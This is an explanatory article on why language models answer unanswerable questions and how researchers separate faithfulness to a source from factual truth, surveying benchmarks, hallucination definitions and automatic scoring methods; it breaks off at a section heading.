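# Why Language Models Answer Unanswerable Questions, and What That Means for Faithfulness

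## What makes a question unanswerable, and what should a model do with one?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. People ask questions of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models. Some of these questions are unanswerable, meaning that the evidence available to the model does not settle them. The model can abstain by replying that it does not know, that the text it was given does not contain the answer, or that the question makes a false assumption. Often it answers anyway, in the same tone it uses for facts.

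One example of an unanswerable question comes from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) presented in *Know What You Don't Know*. A passage in the test lists American conservation measures, including a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A reader can learn the year of the Act from the passage, but not the name of the treaty. If asked for that name, a typical invented reply is "The 1937 treaty was the Bald Eagle Protection Act". The name is of roughly the right type and comes from the next clause. The person who wrote the question had marked that answer as a plausible mistake. Across the test, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that about half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the marked mistake, for both human readers and computer systems.

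The passage in this example is the model's context, the text it receives along with the question. A model also has parametric knowledge, the information training has stored in its weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Training starts with pretraining, when the model practises predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes how it responds. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers typically fine-tune the model to follow instructions, then adjust it towards replies people prefer, and more recently reward it for answers a program can check.

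*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) gives a definition that was written for tests combining images and text but fits most of this research. A question is answerable if the available evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer. It is unanswerable if nobody could reliably determine an answer from that evidence, including when several answers are equally defensible.

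Whether a question is unanswerable depends on what counts as "available evidence". The 1937 treaty presumably had a name, and a model may have seen it in pretraining. If the task is to answer from the passage, the question is still unanswerable, and the treaty's real name would be a true but unsupported answer. Without the passage, the same question is an ordinary factual one.

### Kinds of unanswerable question

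Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the questions in 20 datasets into six kinds, but warned that the kinds overlap and do not cover everything. The treaty question is the kind whose context lacks a detail, and adding one sentence to the passage would make it answerable.

Other questions contain something false. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) cites a Google search for the Harry Potter film that came out in 2008. No Harry Potter film came out that year, because the sixth was delayed until 2009. An underspecified question leaves out information the asker has to supply. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight.

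Other questions have no known answer, at least for now. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) includes one such question, "Are we alone in the universe?" It also includes subjective questions, such as whether one would rather be shot into space or explore the depths of the sea, where the answer depends on who is replying.

Stale questions, whose answers have changed since the model was trained, fit least well with the other kinds of unanswerable question because their answers are often publicly available. For example, newspapers report who leads a country after an election. Kirichenko and colleagues count a question as stale if its correct answer has changed since the latest knowledge cut-off date among the models, so the label depends on that date as well as the question. A model trained a year later may know the new answer, and an older model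 may find it with a search engine.

The right reply depends on the kind of unanswerable question. The film question needs a correction. The dog owner needs a clarifying question or a conditional answer (a 10 kg dog would get 50 mg at the prescribed rate). For a subjective question, the model can lay out the considerations without picking a side. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts this as a form of abstention, along with admitting ignorance and rejecting the question. When the context lacks the answer, its absence can be what the reader wanted to find out. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts reviewed 573 unanswerable questions about companies' privacy policies. They judged 32% of the relevant questions vague or ambiguous. Of the relevant questions that were well formed, 95.7% asked for something that a privacy policy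 could reasonably contain but that the policy in question left out. If a customer asks about selling location data and the policy has no clause on it, a bare "I don't know" would hide that fact.

Models often decline to answer a question and then suppose what the answer might be, which Wen and colleagues call partial abstention. Wen and colleagues also count refusals of harmful requests as abstention. Those refusals are a separate matter, because a request for a dangerous recipe may have a good answer that the model withholds for other reasons.

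### Questions without an answer and models without the knowledge

A small model may be unable to name the mayor of a provincial town, even though the answer is on record. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, formally distinguishes such gaps in a model's knowledge from gaps in human knowledge. A piece of knowledge is "model-specific unknown" if there are question-and-answer pairs that could test it, but the model gives the right answer a probability below some threshold ε however the question is worded. It is "model-agnostic unknown" if no such pairs exist, because no human knows the answer.

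Much of the research does not make this distinction. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) uses almost the same low-probability condition and calls the result "unanswerable knowledge", although the failure is the model's. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (2024) uses what the model knows to divide questions into those that "can be answered" and those that cannot. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) is about teaching models to decline questions whose answers they do not know, and treats work on questions with no known answer as part of the same effort.

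Mixing the two is understandable, because the desirable reply to both can be "I don't know" and the undesirable reply to both is an invention. But the remedies differ, since a bigger training set or a web search may turn up the mayor's name, while no search will reveal next decade's best-performing share. The signs to look for may also differ, because a model could lack a fact without anything in the question showing it. Wen and colleagues therefore score the two separately. One function rates how answerable the question is, another rates the model's confidence in its reply, and a zero on either is enough for full abstention.

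### How researchers build the tests

To measure any of this, researchers need large sets of questions that they know to be answerable or unanswerable. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each paragraph of a Wikipedia article that could not be answered from the paragraph. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. Without the second rule, a system could sometimes abstain without reading closely. If a question asked which company began in 1992, for example, the system would only need to notice that the paragraph named no company. The workers produced 53,775 such questions. In a sample of 100, the most common methods were swapping a name, number or date (21 questions) and using an antonym (20), while 7 questions were in fact answerable. The human-written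 questions were harder for the best system of 2018, which scored at least 15 points higher on questions that a program had made unanswerable by editing words or by pairing a question with another paragraph.

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) objected in *Natural Questions* that a system needs little reasoning to spot a question that someone wrote to be unanswerable. Asai and Choi's figures partly support this objection. A classifier that saw only the questions of SQuAD 2.0 judged answerability correctly 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A strong reading system that also saw the paragraphs reached 94%. Answerability is therefore hard to judge from the questions alone, but the mismatch between a question and a short paragraph is easy to detect, at least for a specialised system.

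For Natural Questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used real Google searches instead. An annotator received a search of eight words or more with a Wikipedia page from the top five results, and marked the part of the page that answered it. Annotators marked nothing in 51% of the examples. The reasons varied. Asai and Choi found questions that were answered on another page, questions with false premises, and questions whose answer the annotator had missed, such as the name of the actress who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* reports that 20 of a sample of 100 unanswerable items were not questions. Asai and Choi also found that two annotators of Natural Questions agreed on whether a question was answerable 79% of the time.

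Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, turned this collection into a short-context test for language models. An answerable item pairs a question with the paragraph that answers it. For an unanswerable item, they used a paragraph from the same article that the annotator had not marked, choosing the one closest in meaning to the question, as measured by a separate model that compares sentences. Such a paragraph can look as if it answers the question. Some items labelled unanswerable may in fact be answerable, because the annotators of Natural Questions marked only the earliest sufficient part of a page, and a later paragraph may repeat the answer.

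*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) is more tightly controlled. Its questions take two to four steps. To say who succeeded the first president of Namibia, a reader must first find out that the first president was Sam Nujoma and then look for his successor. To make a question unanswerable, Trivedi and colleagues pick one step at random and build a context of 20 paragraphs in which the answer to that step never appears. The question stays word for word the same, so a system cannot tell from the wording whether it is answerable, and a system scores zero on a pair if it misjudges either version. One of the researchers checked 50 items by hand and agreed with the label on 45. Slobodkin and colleagues use a shorter variant that replaces the missing paragraph with a similar but unhelpful one. A model that learned Namibian history in training could answer correctly without the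 missing paragraph, but the test would still count that as a failure to abstain.

Yin and colleagues wanted questions that didn't depend on a context, because, they argued, SQuAD 2.0's questions become answerable once someone supplies more information. They gathered 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators, who could use search engines, all judged unanswerable. They then added 2,337 answerable questions from older datasets, chosen because they were similar in meaning to the unanswerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) still tests models on the resulting dataset, SelfAware.

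Some of its labels are debatable. One example of a question with "too many variables" concerns a boy who has earned 6 dollars and 18 dollars and spends "3 or 5" a week, and asks how long the money will last. One might answer eight weeks or just under five. Yin and colleagues asked two volunteers to spot the unanswerable questions, and they scored about 85 out of 100, which suggests that the border is blurred for people too. Yin and colleagues also assume that models know the answers to the answerable questions, since Wikipedia contains them, yet GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, got only 43% of these right. A model that honestly said "I don't know" to the others would have lost marks, so the scores don't cleanly separate questions that have no answer from questions whose answer the model doesn't know.

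The Known-Unknown Questions in *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) also come without context. Crowdworkers were given a category and wrote a question for it, along with the reason nobody can answer it. A majority vote of three further judgements then confirmed the category. The dataset has 3,437 of these questions and a matching set of 3,447 answerable ones. The categories include the future, unsolved problems, false assumptions and counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if the United States had lost its war of independence. Historians write about such counterfactuals, and a thoughtful answer to one should not count as a hallucination.

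### Four outcomes and what to count

A model can answer or abstain, whether or not the question is answerable. Suppose a model is given 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, and abstains on 2 of the answerable ones and 10 of the unanswerable ones.

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable (50) | 48 | 2 (false abstentions) |
| Unanswerable (50) | 40 (unsupported answers) | 10 |

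The unsupported-answer rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-abstention rate is 2 out of 50, or 4%. Precision is the share of abstentions that were in order, 10 out of 12, or 83%. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model caught, 10 out of 50, or 20%. F1 combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × 0.83 × 0.20 / (0.83 + 0.20) ≈ 0.32

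So this model is usually right when it abstains, but it seldom does. Its coverage, the share of all questions it answers, is 88%.

F1 can be misleading because a program that abstains on everything can score well. On these questions it would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, giving an F1 of 67%, twice that of the model above. The score also depends on the mix of questions. Based on the sizes of the test sets used by Slobodkin and colleagues, abstaining on everything would earn an F1 of about 57% on MuSiQue, 67% on SQuAD 2.0 and 82% on Natural Questions, where unanswerable questions outnumber the others by more than two to one. An F1 of 80% would therefore be far better than blanket abstention on MuSiQue but slightly worse on Natural Questions. Recall alone is even easier to inflate. For SelfAware, *Abstain-R1* reports only the refusal rate on unanswerable questions, and a model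 that refused everything would score 100% on that measure.

The four outcomes also leave out whether the 48 answers were correct. Slobodkin and colleagues ignore correctness when they compute F1 because they want to know only whether the model tried to answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues split the answered questions further, counting wrong answers to answerable questions separately from answers to unanswerable ones.

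Researchers also have to decide what counts as abstaining. Yin and colleagues compare each reply with a set of sentences that express uncertainty, and count it as abstaining if the similarity is above a threshold. Kirichenko and colleagues use a second language model to judge the replies, and found it was right 88% of the time on a sample labelled by people. At that error rate, small differences between models are unreliable.

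Some methods produce a score instead of a yes or no, such as an estimate of how likely a question is to be unanswerable. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such a score ranks unanswerable questions above answerable ones. Pairing every unanswerable question in the example with every answerable one makes 2,500 pairs. If the unanswerable question has the higher score in 2,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for abstaining, so a model can rank questions well and still answer nearly all of them.

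Researchers use the word "overconfident" in two ways. Slobodkin and colleagues apply it to a model that answers when it should abstain, regardless of the probabilities involved. Elsewhere the word refers to calibration, which *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* defines as agreement between a model's estimated confidence and its actual correctness. A model that attaches 90% confidence to its answers and gets 60% of them right is overconfident in this sense, even if every question was answerable. A model that attaches 5% confidence to its guesses and gets one in twenty right is well calibrated, but its behaviour is still overconfident if it states those guesses as facts instead of abstaining. The calibration sense hardly applies to some unanswerable questions, such as whether outer space beats the bottom of the sea, because nobody can count how often a model answered them correctly.

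## How does a faithful answer differ from a true one?

If a model supplied the real name of the 1937 whaling treaty from memory, its answer would be true, but a reader could not confirm it from the passage. Researchers therefore judge a response on both faithfulness, which means that the source it should rely on supports all its claims, and factuality, which means that those claims are true.

Suppose a model receives this passage: "The Brooklyn Bridge links Manhattan with Brooklyn. It opened in 1893." The bridge really opened in 1883. John Roebling designed it, but the passage does not mention a designer. Claims about the bridge can then fall into any cell of this grid:

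| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the passage | It links Manhattan with Brooklyn. | It opened in 1893. |
| Unfaithful to the passage | John Roebling designed it. | Gustave Eiffel designed it. |

If the user asks who designed the bridge, "The answer is not in the passage" is a faithful reply because its only claim is about the passage, and that claim is correct. "Nobody knows who designed it" also gives no name, but it is false and the passage does not support it. The first reply would be unfaithful if the user asked when the bridge opened, because the passage gives a date.

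A true answer can also contradict the source, as "1883" would here. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is right about water but unfaithful to the passage.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) counts a claim s as supported by a source P if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". A short answer has to be expanded first, so "John Roebling" becomes "John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge". Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave factuality out of the test and suggest judging the quality of the source separately. "According to the passage, the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1893" therefore passes if the passage gives that date, even though the bridge opened in 1883.

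A source can support a claim without stating it word for word. A paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out. Support is less clear when the reader also needs outside knowledge. If a source gives the running times of three films, which add up to 558 minutes, the reader must already know that the films make up the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy to accept 558 minutes as its length. Annotators may disagree about how much outside knowledge a reader can use.

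Researchers also call a written-out chain of reasoning "faithful" if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *GRACE* (2026) distinguishes this sense from faithfulness to a context. Some researchers also call a reply faithful if the doubt it expresses matches the model's own uncertainty.

### Unfaithful summaries of news articles

The distinction comes largely from research on automatic summarisation, where the source is the article being summarised. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) tried to reduce "fake summaries" by giving a model facts extracted from the source sentence along with the sentence itself. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues then measured how often summaries included content that their articles didn't support, and how often that content was true.

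They used XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the journalist's introductory sentence serves as the summary. For each of 500 articles, they took the journalist's sentence and the summaries from four summarisation systems, making 2,500 article-summary pairs. Three trained annotators read each pair and marked any words that the article did not support.

The annotators sorted these into intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the article, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add material that is not in it. One article was about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and named Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. A system called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error because both Khan and the office appear in the article. Another system called Goldsmith "Nigel", which is an extrinsic error because that name does not appear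 in the article.

Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as a hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63% to 72% of summaries and intrinsic ones in 17% to 20%. The journalists' own sentences were no more faithful, since 77% of them contained a hallucination, usually an addition. Maynez and colleagues assumed these sentences were true without checking them. If they were true, a high rate of unfaithfulness need not mean a high rate of error.

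Most of the systems' unfaithful summaries were also false. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check 1,869 system summaries that contained hallucinations. The best system started from a pretrained model, and 26.9% of its summaries were faithful, while another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. They did not fact-check the faithful summaries, so a summary that repeated a mistake in a BBC article would have counted as a success.

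In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found far more true additions. In one of their examples, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", but the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct, and they help a reader who does not know him.

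Cao and colleagues collected 800 summaries of XSum articles, all written by a system called BART, and checked each of the 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in them. The articles supported 1,921. BART had added another 862, of which 441 (51%) were true. The remaining 55 were intrinsic hallucinations, which they set aside.

Part of the gap between 51% and less than 10% comes from how the studies counted. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, and one wrong detail was enough to make a summary false. One summary they discuss correctly dates the mayoral election to 2016, a date the article doesn't give, but calls the candidate "Zac Goldwin". They count that summary as false, while Cao and colleagues would count one true addition and one false one. But the method Cao and colleagues used misses errors that involve no name or number, such as reporting that a candidate won an election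 when he had only won his party's nomination. The two studies also tested different systems, so neither figure is a general rate.

Bao and colleagues later labelled an addition a "benign" hallucination if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. They studied 660 summaries by ten models, and benign additions were the worst fault in 21% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That figure applies only to difficult cases, because they chose passages whose summaries had divided automatic detectors. Annotators found borderline cases difficult too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.75 on summaries that were either consistent or clearly bad, but 0.58 when they also had to pick out "questionable" ones.

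### What counts as a hallucination?

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. The description of Khan as a "former London mayor" would change from intrinsic to extrinsic if the article neither confirms nor contradicts it.

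An answer to an unanswerable question can be intrinsic or extrinsic. In the treaty example, "the Bald Eagle Protection Act" is intrinsic on both definitions, because it reuses a name from the passage and conflicts with the passage, which dates the Act to 1940. A treaty name from outside the passage would normally be extrinsic.

Ji and colleagues also tried to settle the use of "factuality" by following Maynez and colleagues in reserving it for truth about the world. They note that other researchers judge factuality against the source, which makes it the same as faithfulness. For instance, *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase "faithfulness, or factuality, with respect to the input documents". A high "factuality" score in such a paper does not show that the summaries are true.

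*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats the training data as a second source, alongside the context. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the context or adds something the context does not support. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. Both definitions depend on consistency with a source, so a false statement is not necessarily a hallucination.

They illustrate this with questions about the Olympics. In late 2024, a user asks a model which Summer Olympics were the most recent. The model's training data ends in September 2023, and it names Tokyo. The answer is out of date but agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination. In another example, a document says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it contradicts the document, so it is an intrinsic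 hallucination.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, take nearly the opposite view. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, while noting that others define them by the lack of a basis in the training data or prompt. Applied to the Brooklyn Bridge passage, the three definitions give different verdicts:

| Claim | Ji and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Kalai and colleagues |
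|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1893 | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| It opened in 1883 | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Not a hallucination |
| Roebling designed it | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Not a hallucination |
| Eiffel designed it | Extrinsic | Fits both definitions | Hallucination |

Bang and colleagues justify their scheme on practical grounds. Abstaining when uncertain prevents hallucinations but doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, which retrieving documents can do. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. Bang and colleagues criticise this division because it treats an out-of-date answer as a hallucination.

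But their own standard is hard to apply. Outsiders seldom know exactly what a model trained on, so Bang and colleagues assume that the training data includes Wikipedia and write questions from its pages. They also do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if the statement is a myth from a single web page.

### Why answering an unanswerable question is unfaithful

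Despite these disagreements, a short argument connects unanswerable questions with faithfulness:

1. If the context leaves a question unanswerable, it does not establish any one answer.
2. A substantive answer claims that a particular answer is right.
3. A faithful response makes no claim that its source does not support.

A substantive answer is therefore unfaithful if the model presents it as coming from the context. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so "Roebling" and "Eiffel" are unfaithful for the same reason. Roebling is the better answer for someone who wants to know about the bridge, but the user can't learn what is in the passage from either name.

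Researchers often rely on this connection without stating it. Slobodkin and colleagues present unanswerable questions as a primary issue for the faithfulness of responses. *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) describes answers with no basis in the context as "ungrounded", meaning that they cannot be attributed to the source.

FaithEval, a 2024 test of faithfulness, has 2,400 items whose context is relevant but lacks a necessary detail, and the model has to reply "unknown". *Thomson* (2026) gives an example that asks whether more people drove alone or shared a car in 2009, but the context has only 2015 figures for people who shared a car. A model that answered "people who drive alone" might well be right, but it would still fail because the context doesn't support the answer. According to *aiXamine* (2025), another part of the test includes contexts that state falsehoods, such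 as that wood is magnetic, and the model has to answer as if they were true.

If one document calls a character Anna and another calls her Maria, each name has some support, but the documents together do not settle the question, so a faithful answer reports both names. Answering only "Anna" misrepresents the documents as a whole, even though one of them contains that name. FaithEval has 1,500 items of this sort and requires the model to report the conflict.

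A model can also be unfaithful when the context contains an answer, so the converse of the argument does not hold. For example, a model might answer "1883" to a question about the passage's date.

A model could also satisfy a definition based only on claims by replying "I don't know" to every question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by testing each question with two contexts, one that contains the key information and one that lacks it. A faithful model answers with the first and abstains with the second. In the bridge example, adding "John Roebling designed it" to the passage should change the reply from "I don't know" to "John Roebling".

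Under this definition, false abstention is also a failure of faithfulness. When the context is insufficient, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* counts both correct and wrong answers against the model, but separates them because a correct answer may have come from the model's parametric knowledge.

### When the context is not the only source

The argument applies to answers that a model presents as coming from the context, but users do not always want such answers. Someone who pastes in an article about the Brooklyn Bridge and asks who designed it may just want the name, in which case "The passage does not say" would be faithful but not very useful. A lawyer who asks whether a contract contains a termination clause, however, needs to know what is in that contract, and an answer based on typical contracts could do serious damage.

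Researchers disagree about whether an answer should keep to its source by default. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve a summary. Ji and colleagues report that tolerance for hallucination is very low in summarisation and higher in conversation, where a system also has to be engaging.

So the argument shows only that the context does not support the answer, not that a model should always abstain when the context lacks one. This lack of support still matters to the user who just wants the name, because when a model answers from memory without saying so, the user cannot tell from the reply whether it is right. About half of the additions that Cao and colleagues checked were false, and a reader with only the article and the summary could not have told which ones.

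A model can avoid this by marking where its answer comes from: "The passage doesn't name the designer. From general knowledge, it was John Roebling." The first sentence is faithful to the passage. The second isn't presented as coming from the passage, so it should be judged on whether it is true. This is a form of the partial abstention that Wen and colleagues describe, and it serves both the lawyer and the curious reader. A test that accepts only "unknown" may still mark the answer down for adding a name, even though the addition misleads nobody about the passage.

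Neeman and colleagues trained models to give two answers, one from the context and one from memory. They built some training examples by altering passages, for instance by replacing "Ukraine" with "Brazil" in a list of a country's neighbours. When asked which country borders both Belarus and Romania, the model should then answer "Brazil" from the context and "Ukraine" from memory. Other examples had no passage or an unrelated one, and the model had to mark the context as having no answer.

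After training on all of these, the largest model correctly abstained from giving a contextual answer for 99.5% of unrelated passages. When trained without the altered passages, it did so for only 36%. Unrelated passages are easy, though, because the model only has to detect a change of subject. The passages in SQuAD 2.0 are harder because they contain something that looks like an answer.

Marking the source of an answer tells the user which standard to apply, but the label "from memory" is not fully reliable either. Neeman and colleagues asked their model a question about a man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. With the original passage, its answer from memory was Scott Disick. When they replaced the man named in the passage with Jason Momoa, its answer from memory became Kanye West. The question had not changed, so the passage must have influenced the answer that supposedly came from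 memory.

When a question comes with no context, the answer has no supplied source to be faithful to, so only factuality applies. Factuality works well enough for judging answers to a question with a false premise. For example, Bang and colleagues ask models about Storyhouse, an invented bookshop in Hong Kong, and any description of its unique collection of novels is false.

A flat "yes" to a question such as "Are we alone in the universe?" might be true, and nobody can currently show that it is false, but it wrongly suggests that someone knows the answer. Some researchers deal with such answers by counting any claim they cannot verify as an error. Cao and colleagues labelled an added name "non-factual" if they could find nothing online to confirm or refute it, and Bang and colleagues count unverifiable answers to their short factual questions as hallucinations.

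Treating the training data as the source does not solve this. Bang and colleagues list unsolved scientific problems among the causes of extrinsic hallucination, because the training data contains no solutions to them. But they exempt controversial statements that have supporting evidence in the training data. People have argued both sides of whether life exists elsewhere, so a confident "yes" and a confident "no" could both be exempt.

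## How is unfaithful text detected and scored?

The most reliable way to find unsupported claims is to have people compare each response with its source, as Maynez and colleagues' annotators did with news summaries. Because this is slow, researchers have built programs to automate it. These programs differ in how much text they check at a time and how they turn the results into a score.

Suppose a vet gives a dog's owner this note: "Dr Osei examined Bella, a 10 kg spaniel, on 3 March and diagnosed a flea allergy. Give one 5 mg prednisone tablet every morning, with food, for seven days. Bella may drink more than usual."

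The owner asks a language model to explain the note, and it replies: "Bella is a spaniel and weighs 10 kg. Dr Osei examined her on 3 March and diagnosed a flea allergy. Give her one 5 mg prednisone tablet twice a day, with food, for seven days. Prednisone is a steroid. She may drink more than usual."

The reply doubles the daily dose. It also adds a fact about prednisone that is true but not in the note.

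### Entailment and question answering

An entailment model is a classifier that estimates whether one piece of text implies another. Such models typically learn from pairs of sentences, and Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blamed this mismatch for their poor results on whole documents. Their method splits the document and the summary into sentences, scores pairs with one sentence from each, and combines the scores. In Bella's case, the sentence about the dose should score low because it conflicts with the note. "Prednisone is a steroid" should also score low because nothing in the note implies it.

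Comparing pairs of sentences works less well when the evidence for a claim is spread over several sentences, as it may be for a claim about George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out.

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, took another route with a scorer called QAGS. Its premise is that a faithful summary and its source should give similar answers to the same questions. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) sets out three steps:

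1. One model writes questions about the summary whose answers are names or key phrases in it.
2. Another model answers the questions from the source.
3. The scorer compares the two sets of answers.

For Bella, one question might be "How often should she take the tablet?" The answer is "twice a day" in the reply but "every morning" in the note, so the mismatch reveals the error and its location. "What kind of drug is prednisone?" is harder because the note doesn't answer it. If the question-answering model guesses "a steroid" when given the note, instead of abstaining, its answer matches the reply and the scorer doesn't detect that the reply added this information.

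*TRUE* (2022) compared scorers across many datasets. Entailment and question-based methods did better than the other approaches, and combining them worked best.

### Splitting a response into claims

A sentence can be partly right, like the one about Bella's dose. *FActScore* (2023) therefore scores "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same two steps. A language model first lists the claims in a response, and a model then checks each one against a knowledge source. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total. Bella's reply contains ten claims:

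| Claim | Does the note support it? |
|---|---|
| Bella is a spaniel | Yes |
| Bella weighs 10 kg | Yes |
| Dr Osei examined her on 3 March | Yes |
| Dr Osei diagnosed a flea allergy | Yes |
| Each dose is one 5 mg prednisone tablet | Yes |
| She takes it twice a day | No, the note has once a day |
| She takes it with food | Yes |
| The course lasts seven days | Yes |
| Prednisone is a steroid | No, though it is true |
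| She may drink more than usual | Yes |

Eight of the ten claims have support, so the score is 0.8. The method counts every claim equally, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* lists, so a reply with the right dose but the wrong weight and date would also score 0.8, though it would be much safer to follow. Deleting the harmless sentence about steroids would raise the score to 8 out of 9, or 0.89, and leave the double dose in place. Adding ten trivial supported claims, such as "Bella is a dog", would raise it from 0.8 to 0.9.

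The score also depends on the knowledge source. If the source is the vet's note, the score measures faithfulness, and the steroid claim counts against the reply. If the source is a veterinary encyclopedia, the steroid claim would pass, but the claims about Bella would fail because the encyclopedia has no entry on her. A score based on a broad reference work comes closer to measuring factuality.

*OpenFActScore* also lists the assumption that the knowledge source does not contradict itself. The documents that call the same character both Anna and Maria violate this assumption, so a checker that finds either name could mark it as supported.

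The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), from 2024, measures factuality by checking claims with Google searches. Bang and colleagues explain that its main score, F1@K, combines precision with a form of recall. Precision is the share of claims that have support, as in FActScore. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. K is a length that people are thought to prefer. If Bella's reply had the same eight supported claims out of ten and K were 20, precision would be 0.8 and recall 0.4, giving an F1@20 of 0.53.

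The choice of K greatly affects F1@K scores. Bang and colleagues cite results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 but 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but its F1@64 was only 73.5. F1@K stops a model from scoring well with one safe sentence, but it favours long answers, even when a source supports only a short one.

The search tool matters less, at least for counting supported claims. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a tool that searches Wikipedia and compared the resulting counts with SAFE's. The counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. Both scorers are automatic, so these correlations don't measure whether either one matches human judgments.

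### Language models as judges

Checking every claim with a large model is expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to create training examples with realistic errors, then trained much smaller models on them. The models learned to check each fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences, as checking Harrison's age requires. The best one, with 770 million weights, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of existing datasets, and *MiniCheck* reports that it costs 400 times less. Companies also offer such checks as a service. Developers using Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, for example, submit a candidate answer, a list of facts and a citation threshold.

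The other approach is to give a general-purpose language model written instructions and ask it to judge the text. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach because specialised classifiers could handle only short texts or could not do the reasoning required. Its test, built by Google DeepMind and Google Research, has 1,719 examples, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words), a request, and an instruction to use only the document. The judge models' prompts keep the older entailment criterion, defining a "supported" sentence as one that the context entails.

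In FACTS Grounding, judges first decide whether a response addresses the request well enough to be eligible, then whether the document supports every claim in the response that needs support. A single unsupported claim makes the whole response "inaccurate", so Bella's reply would score 0 instead of 0.8. Correcting the dose might not raise the score, because the remark about steroids would remain.

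Failing a response for even one unsupported claim catches a dangerous error that an average would dilute, but the pass rate can be lower than the share of claims that are supported. If every response has ten claims, and each claim independently has a 96.5% chance of being supported, only about 70% of responses would pass.

The wording of the judges' instructions also strongly affects their verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts against human labels. GPT-4o passed 94% of the responses that people had judged ungrounded when it was asked for one verdict on the whole response, but 32% when it was asked to label each sentence and quote the supporting text.

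### What happens to an abstention

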